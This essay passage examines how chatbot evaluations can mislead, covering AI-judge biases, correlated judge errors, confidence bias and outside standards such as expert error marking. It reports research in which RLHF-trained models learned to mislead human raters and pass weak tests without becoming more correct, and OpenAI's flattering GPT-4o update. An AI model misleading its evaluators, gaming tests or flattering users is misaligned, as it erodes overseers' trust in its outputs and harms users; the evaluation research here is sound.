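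Another of their experiments is better evidence for their conclusion. The judges saw one answer that followed all the instructions and one that broke one to three of them. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores stayed about as accurate as before. Rounding can't explain this. If tone added the same amount in both formats, an answer that still scored lower after the rewrite should also have lost the comparison. So tone does seem to affect these judges more when they compare answers than when they score them, though the gap between 35% and 9% probably exaggerates the difference.

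The flip rates also need a baseline. All three features produced almost the same rate, which is odd if each has its own appeal. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that o3-mini improved the answers whatever it was asked to add, because it is much newer than the chatbots that wrote them. Having o3-mini rewrite the answers without adding a feature would show how many flips come from rewriting alone.

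In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges of recorded and synthetic speech. In one experiment, they raised the volume of 80 clips by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder versions, choosing them 54% to 62% of the time. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and original clips identical scores but chose the louder ones 59% of the time, so its scores alone would have suggested that volume had no effect.

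A different judge, UniSRM, gave 86% of clips the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, and its average score barely moved. When it compared the two versions, it chose the padded one only 7% of the time. Rounding is a poor explanation for such a large gap, because a strong dislike of the padding should have lowered at least some scores. Comparing the clips may have created the preference rather than revealed one that was missing from the scores. The reverse happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored clips with half a second of silence at each end 0.59 points higher on a 10-point scale but showed almost no preference when it compared them with the originals.

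Huo and colleagues had 15 people listen to and compare some of the same clips, which helps show which preferences are specific to the AI judges. When two clips expressed the same meaning but one used a fuller sentence, the judges chose the fuller one 71% of the time. The listeners chose it 55% of the time, which could be due to chance. The listeners chose the louder clip 61% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did, so replacing the AI judges with people would not have exposed the preference for loud speech.

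Scoring doesn't protect against every bias, either. Earlier studies found that AI judges give lower scores to answers in languages with less training data. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, looked for the same bias in comparisons, using professional translations to keep the content fixed. When the question was in English, most judges picked the correct answer more often when only that answer was in English. Scoring also has its own artifacts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that reordering the possible scores listed in a prompt changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

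The company should therefore report the average change in score as well as the share of verdicts that flip. It can then convert that change into an expected win rate, as it did for the training gain. Adding a tone that raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations should raise the win rate from 50% to about 53%. If the win rate in actual comparisons is 65%, the tone influences people or AI judges more when they compare responses than when they score them.

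### Why one AI judge is one rater

If the company uses a single AI model as its judge in every format, any consistent preference in the model's judgments can affect both its scores and its choices. Agreement between the two is evidence that the model is consistent, but the judgments still come from only one rater.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such judges repeat one another's mistakes. They had five small open-weight models judge 1,133 pairs with a known better answer, each in two ways, by choosing directly and by giving Likert scores first. This made ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.206, and a standard formula converts that into an effective number of independent judges:

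n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

The correlation between errors was 0.19 higher within a model family than across families on a second dataset, but 0.08 lower on the main dataset. Changing the format therefore sometimes removed more shared errors than changing the model did. These models were right only 63% of the time, and many of their errors were probably noise that differed between formats. A consistent bias toward confident answers would not differ in that way, so the company can't rely on a change of format to remove it.

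Adding a judge from a second model family helps expose preferences specific to one family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own provider. The company should therefore include a judge from a different provider than its chatbot.

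Even so, models from different families share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As the number of judges, k, grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would be right 99.99% of the time.

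More accurate judges were not more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested leading 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of 0.07, making the pair equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, compared with about 1.3 for two leading models. But the small models made far more mistakes. Adding five of them to six leading models raised majority accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the original three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found correlated errors across vendors and across two different kinds of AI judge.

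This dependence also affects significance tests. If ten AI judges compare 100 pairs, the company has 100 observations, not 1,000. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues got a significant result 79% of the time when they treated every vote as separate and 52% of the time when they counted each pair once.

The effective number of judges reflects their average mistakes on ordinary pairs. It can be high even if every judge favours flattery, so the company should run the fixed-quality test on each judge it uses.

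### A chatbot that only became more confident

Suppose training did nothing to the company's chatbot except make it sound surer of itself, and raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. The chatbot could still pass in all three formats:

| Format | Result | What the company would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | The mean rises from 5.0 to 5.4 | The answers improved |
| Pairwise comparison | New answers win 59% of the time | The whole gain carried over |
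| Multi-attribute rating | Accuracy rises by 0.5 and clarity by 0.2 | The answers became more accurate |

The last row is especially misleading. In the earlier calculation of how ratings of one attribute spill over into another, these two figures implied a real gain in accuracy and none in clarity. The crossed design wouldn't help either, because it can't detect a bias that the formats share.

To catch the problem, the company rewrites both the old and the new answers in a plain and a confident tone, using the same rewriter for all four versions. A separate group rates how confident each version sounds, so that the company can match the plain versions to the old chatbot's usual tone and the confident ones to the new chatbot's. Two possible sets of average ratings are:

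| Answers | Only more confident: plain version | Only more confident: confident version | Really better: plain version | Really better: confident version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| New | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

In both cases, raters score confident versions 0.4 points higher, so they are biased. But the bias explains the training gain only in the first case, where old and new answers get the same rating once their tone matches. In the second case, the new answers still score 0.4 points higher when the tone matches. A company that rewrote only the old answers would find the bias in both cases and might wrongly dismiss a real improvement.

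The same pattern should appear in the other formats. If the chatbot only became more confident, the new answers' win rate should fall from 59% to 50% when both answers have the same tone, and their lead in rated accuracy should disappear.

About 140 independent ratings of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point effect of tone. Showing that the gain has disappeared takes more ratings. With 140 per version, the margin of error on the difference is 0.28 points, so more than half of the original gain could remain and go undetected. With 1,000 per version, the margin falls to 0.11 points.

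The result can then update the earlier probabilities, which were 0.62 for real quality, 0.07 for a format artifact and 0.31 for a shared bias after the gain carried over to comparisons. Suppose 0.20 of that 0.31 is for a bias toward confident answers. If this bias explains the gain, the new answers have a 0.1 chance of keeping their lead when tone is matched. Under every other explanation, they have a 0.9 chance. If they keep it, the probability of real quality rises to 0.75 and the probability of the confidence bias falls to 0.03. If they lose it, the probability of the confidence bias rises to 0.69 and the probability of real quality falls to 0.24.

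After a good result, the probability of the other shared biases is still 0.13. The company can reduce this probability by testing more features, but it can only test the features it thinks of.

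## Checking the result against an outside standard

After the tone test, shared biases that the company hasn't thought of still have a probability of 0.13. An outside standard can expose those as well, because it doesn't depend on what raters like. If the company claims its new answers contain fewer factual errors, it can have someone count the errors. Psychologists call this criterion evidence. They compare a measure with whatever it is meant to indicate or predict. A university does this when it compares entrance-test scores with students' later grades.

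### What can serve as a standard

| Standard | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answers | Code passes its tests, or an answer matches a key | The tests miss a fault, or the key is wrong |
| Expert error marking | A pharmacist marks every mistake in an answer about medicines | Experts overlook errors or disagree about how much each one matters |
| Later outcomes | A repair that the chatbot explained still holds a month later | Luck decides the outcome, or only satisfied users report it |

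An outside standard is also a measurement, and it can share the raters' bias. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's old answers and 20% of its new ones contain an error, and checkers wrongly flag 5% of the correct answers. The checkers catch 70% of the errors in the old answers but only 50% in the new ones, because the new ones sound more confident. They will then report errors in 18% of the old answers and 14% of the new ones, so the chatbot will seem to have improved although its accuracy hasn't changed.

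Checkers who miss errors equally often in both versions do less damage. If they catch 70% of the errors in each, a real drop in the error rate from 20% to 15% looks like a drop from 18% to about 15%. The company then needs about 2,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with about 900 if the checkers were perfect.

### Training that raised approval but not correctness

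In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to compare people's approval with correctness before and after training. In the first, a small language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

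Raters judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They gave their confidence that the output was correct in five steps from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval did:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
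|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The second row is close to the company's own test. The reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models, while the raters judged single answers. So the gain carried over to another format, other people and a different task, but correctness still didn't improve.

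With 250 questions, the difference between two approval rates has a standard error of up to 4.5 points, so the 6-point rise could be chance, but the 14.3-point rise is much harder to explain that way. In the first experiment, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

These raters had three minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15. With more time, they might have caught many of the false arguments, some of which used invented or selectively chosen evidence. The result applies to raters who can't check everything, so its relevance to a company depends on whether that company's raters can.

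The programming experiment also shows that a verifiable standard can stop working when it is used in training. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model produced more faulty programs that passed the raters' tests. A company that wants to use tests as an outside standard should therefore not train models on them.

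### Answers with a planted mistake

Researchers can also create a standard by planting mistakes. *PersEvalBench* sets in advance how a user's history should affect an answer, then uses a language model to write one answer that follows this rule and one that breaks it. In one scenario, a user insists on an online-only degree, later says that hybrid courses are fine, and then asks for recommendations. The wrong answer still rules out any program that isn't fully online.

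This answer key showed that AI judges were more accurate when choosing between the answers than when scoring each one. But neither format shows what kind of mistake an answer makes. When AI judges had to say whether a single answer used the history too little or too much, they answered "too much" for 26.6% of the answers that used it too little. A developer who relied on those wrong verdicts would make the chatbot use the history less when it should use it more.

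A judge can also score well on planted mistakes by finding fault with every answer. One that always answered "too much" would get credit for 67.7% of the wrong answers, slightly more than any of the four named AI judges, but it would also reject every right answer.

The key also has problems. Two people checked 100 of the 403 scenarios, and in 12 of them the wrong answer didn't contain the intended mistake. The makers rewrote those 12. If the other 303 scenarios had the same fault rate, about 36 faulty pairs remain, and a judge that gave both answers the same score on those pairs may sometimes have been right.

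Two other people judged answers from the same sample without seeing the key. They identified 94% of the answers that failed to use relevant history, compared with 64% for the best of the named AI judges. But they identified only 56% of the answers that used history they shouldn't have. Either people often miss this kind of mistake, or the key is stricter than most users would be.

### Two formats that agreed in machine translation

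Machine translation has the longest record of rating formats agreeing and then failing an outside check. In 2016, researchers produced the official ranking for WMT, the field's annual evaluation, by reading a sentence and a human reference translation, then ordering up to five machine translations of it. The organizers also tried a second method that year, in which crowd workers saw one machine translation beside the reference and scored from 0 to 100 how well it expressed the same meaning.

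The two methods agreed closely. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, report these correlations between systems' overall scores:

| Languages | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.997 |
| Finnish to English | 0.996 |
| Turkish to English | 0.988 |
| English to Russian | 0.975 |
| German to English | 0.964 |
| Russian to English | 0.961 |
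| Romanian to English | 0.920 |

This was a better test than most chatbot developers run, because it changed the raters as well as the format. It was also large, with about 569,000 comparisons and, after the organizers removed unreliable workers, 168,000 scores for meaning. In *Direct Assessment*, slides from the conference, Graham (2016) gave the high correlations as a reason to consider using only scores the next year, and estimated that scoring would take half the time or less. Scores became the official method in 2017.

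In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) checked the method against professional translators. Three translators marked every error, up to five, in each segment (usually a sentence) of translations from WMT 2020. A segment lost 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 if it was completely garbled.

The professionals' ranking differed from the official one, and they placed every human translation above every machine translation. In the official English-to-German scores, one human translation had come first, another fourth and a third last of ten. In Chinese to English, the only human translation with an official score had come last of nine. Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between official scores and error marking for English to German, and a negative one for Chinese to English.

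### What had changed

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6. That makes it possible to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. The published rankings give the following values of Kendall's tau with the professionals' error marking:

| Judgments | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
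| Official WMT scores, 0–100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Professionals ranked the translations in almost the same order whether they scored them or marked errors, so the task had little effect on professionals' rankings. Expertise had a large effect for Chinese to English. Crowd workers scored the two human translations at 5.09 and 5.03 and the best machine translation at 5.11, while professionals scored the human translations at 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine translation at 4.03. If scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, 2,000 segments are enough to measure the gap between human and machine translations to within about 0.06 points, so noise can't explain why the crowd workers missed it. Crowd workers also gave only one score per segment, compared with the professionals' three, but that wouldn't hide a gap of this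 size.

Expertise is a weaker explanation for the English-to-German result. The official scores there came from researchers and translators, yet ordinary crowd workers' scores were much closer to those of the professionals. Sparse data is a likelier cause. WMT had fewer than one usable score for every two segments, and it scored different documents for different systems, so some systems may have been scored on easier texts.

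Context can't explain the differences within the 2020 data, because raters could see the surrounding document in every method. It could explain part of the difference from 2016, when raters judged sentences in isolation.

### A shared bias or better systems?

Rankings and scores may have shared a bias in 2016 that professionals exposed, and some evidence supports this. Both groups of raters in 2016 saw a reference translation, which could lead them to mark down a good translation that was worded differently. The official Chinese-to-English scores in 2020 also relied on a reference, and they placed a human translation last. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. The human translation that came last in English to German was a deliberately free paraphrase, and professionals ranked it third.

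But the systems had changed too. In 2016 they ranged from poor to fairly good, and almost any method can tell those apart. If two methods have equal and independent noise, their correlation is

r = σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_e)

where σ_q is the spread of quality among the systems and σ_e is the noise in their scores. When quality varies five times as much as noise, r is 0.96. When the two are equal, r is 0.50, although neither method has become any worse.

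One weak system can raise the correlation substantially. In the 2016 data, removing the worst of the ten Russian-to-English systems lowers the correlation calculated from the published scores from about 0.96 to 0.78. Part of the remaining disagreement is over a system built from hand-written rules, which researchers ranked ninth and crowd workers ranked fifth.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A mild preference for literal wording would hardly affect a ranking if some systems produced nonsense, but it could decide the ranking if all of them were good. Measuring the bias in 2016 would require professionals to mark errors in that year's translations. Whatever the size of the bias, the agreement held for the 2016 systems, and the organizers relied on it for later ones. A chatbot company has the same problem if it validated its rating form on last year's model and uses it for this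 year's.

### Expert marking as a standard

Expert error marking became part of WMT in 2021, but experts differ in how strictly they mark. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the strictest English-to-German translator assigned 45% more error points than the most lenient. Which translation scores better can also depend on how errors are weighted. A translation with one major error scores worse than one with four minor errors if a major error counts for 5 points, but better if it counts for 3. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and gave a stable ranking. Counting only major errors would have ranked the systems in almost the same order, so the choice of weight probably mattered little here.

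In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rating format affects experts' judgments. Professional translators used three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The ten pairs of translation systems were close in quality, which made the test harder.

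The formats gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the plain choices favoured the other system by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Agreement on single segments was much lower, between 0.54 and 0.65, where 1 would mean that two formats always gave the same result. The translators also agreed only weakly with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.22 and 0.36.

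Translators were inconsistent when they marked errors in one translation at a time. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, they marked the same words in both only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when they saw the two side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. The same translators also found accuracy errors side by side that they had missed before. Some of the improvement could come from practice, because they did the single markings in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024. Still, a company that uses experts to compare two chatbots should probably show them both answers at once.

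### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sometimes an outside standard becomes available only after a model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release it.

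The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before release, the update generally did well on the standard tests. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI normally measures such users' reactions through thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

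Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it decided to trust the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI hasn't published the results for each kind of feedback, so it isn't clear whether thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices both improved. If they did, users' liking for flattery could explain both. The feedback may even have been a correct measure of what users liked that week. But the update failed by a different standard, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which discourage flattery.

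A vague warning from people who know the intended behaviour is a good reason to look for a specific fault before release, and here a test for flattery might have found it. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process, and says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. The case doesn't show that companies should always follow a tester's hunch, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

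### Users' complaints and an AI judge

Users often say what is wrong with an answer, so another outside standard is whether a new answer fixes their complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared this standard with the verdicts of an AI judge. For each of 500 difficult questions, they produced four faulty answers, each with a different kind of planted error (2,000 in total). In one, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts deleted every account. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then revised each answer twice, once after reading a simulated user's complaint and once without it. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

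| | Revised with the complaint | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Judge's preference, planted errors | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Real complaints resolved | 89% | 70% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, called the remaining 35% of the planted-error pairs ties. It preferred the revisions that fixed fewer errors, both in these pairs and for the real complaints. This may not be a mistake, because in most pairs both revisions fixed the error, and the one written without the complaint may have been better in other ways. But in the 205 pairs where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the planted error, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. In the equivalent pairs from real conversations, it chose it 34% of the time.

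The judge could detect the planted errors when the answers were otherwise almost identical, choosing each original over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. It seems to have been less reliable when the two answers also differed in style and organization. Revisions written without the complaint contained more such changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave these changes too much weight.

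The judge did better with revisions by a much weaker model, choosing the only corrected answer in 80.9% of the planted-error pairs. The researchers suspect that models have difficulty judging answers to problems they can't solve. If that is right, an AI judge is least useful on the questions where an outside check on a chatbot matters most.

The standard in this study also came from an AI model, which read the complaint and decided whether each revision resolved it. Its verdicts agreed well with a person's on planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but much less on real complaints (kappa = 0.24). The finding for planted errors is therefore much more reliable than the 34% figure for real conversations.

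### When no standard exists

A company can check parts of an answer even when nobody can look up the answer itself, such as whether one poem about a goldfish is better than another or whether someone should leave a steady job. Advice about leaving a job may misstate the notice period or fail to ask about savings, and a sonnet may not have 14 lines. These checks can show that an answer has got worse in some respect, but a poem that passes them isn't necessarily good.

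The company can also damage some texts on purpose and check whether raters notice. At WMT in 2016, the organizers replaced a run of words in some translations with a random phrase and dropped workers who didn't reliably score the damaged versions lower. Of the 1,307 people who scored translations for meaning, only 735 passed. For poems, the company might swap in a line from a different poem. Someone has to confirm that the change made the text worse, which is harder for creative work. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample of the errors they had planted, 92% of those in technical answers had made the answer wrong, compared with only 59% of those in creative writing. Even a rater who spots every damaged poem may be no better than others at ranking good ones.

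Experts can help, but they may not agree with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts compare long AI-written reports on scientific questions. Two experts judged each comparison, and they gave the same verdict 55% of the time. The figure is 83% if cases where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner count as half a match, so outright reversals were less common than the 55% suggests. The experts also valued different things. One mostly preferred reports that covered the topic well and stayed on it, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

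Experts did not agree more often with an AI judge when they knew the subject better. The judge's overall preference matched theirs in 65% of comparisons when the questions were near their field, and in 57% when they had written the questions themselves. These figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could be chance. Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing experts to suit the purpose. Someone with general knowledge of a field may represent ordinary readers better than a specialist, but a specialist is the better choice for checking details.

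When people value different things, an average can hide a real change. Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the new version's poems beat the old version's in 80% of comparisons among readers who like rhyme and 20% among those who don't. If the two groups are the same size, the overall win rate is 50%, and the chatbot seems not to have changed. The company should report the two results separately and say which readers it is trying to please.

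A company comparing an old and a new chatbot can check their advice by asking users a month later whether they followed it and are glad they did. It should assign users to the two versions at random, because people who seek out a new version may differ from those who don't. Missing replies are a more difficult problem. Suppose 60% of each version's users are glad they followed its advice, and that 30% of the old chatbot's glad users and 10% of its other users reply to the survey. The replies will then be 82% positive. If the new chatbot is friendlier and 40% of its glad users reply, while the rate for its other users is still 10%, its replies will be 86% positive, although its advice is no better. Paying users to reply would reduce this problem, and a difference in reply rates between the two versions would be a sign that the comparison may be biased.
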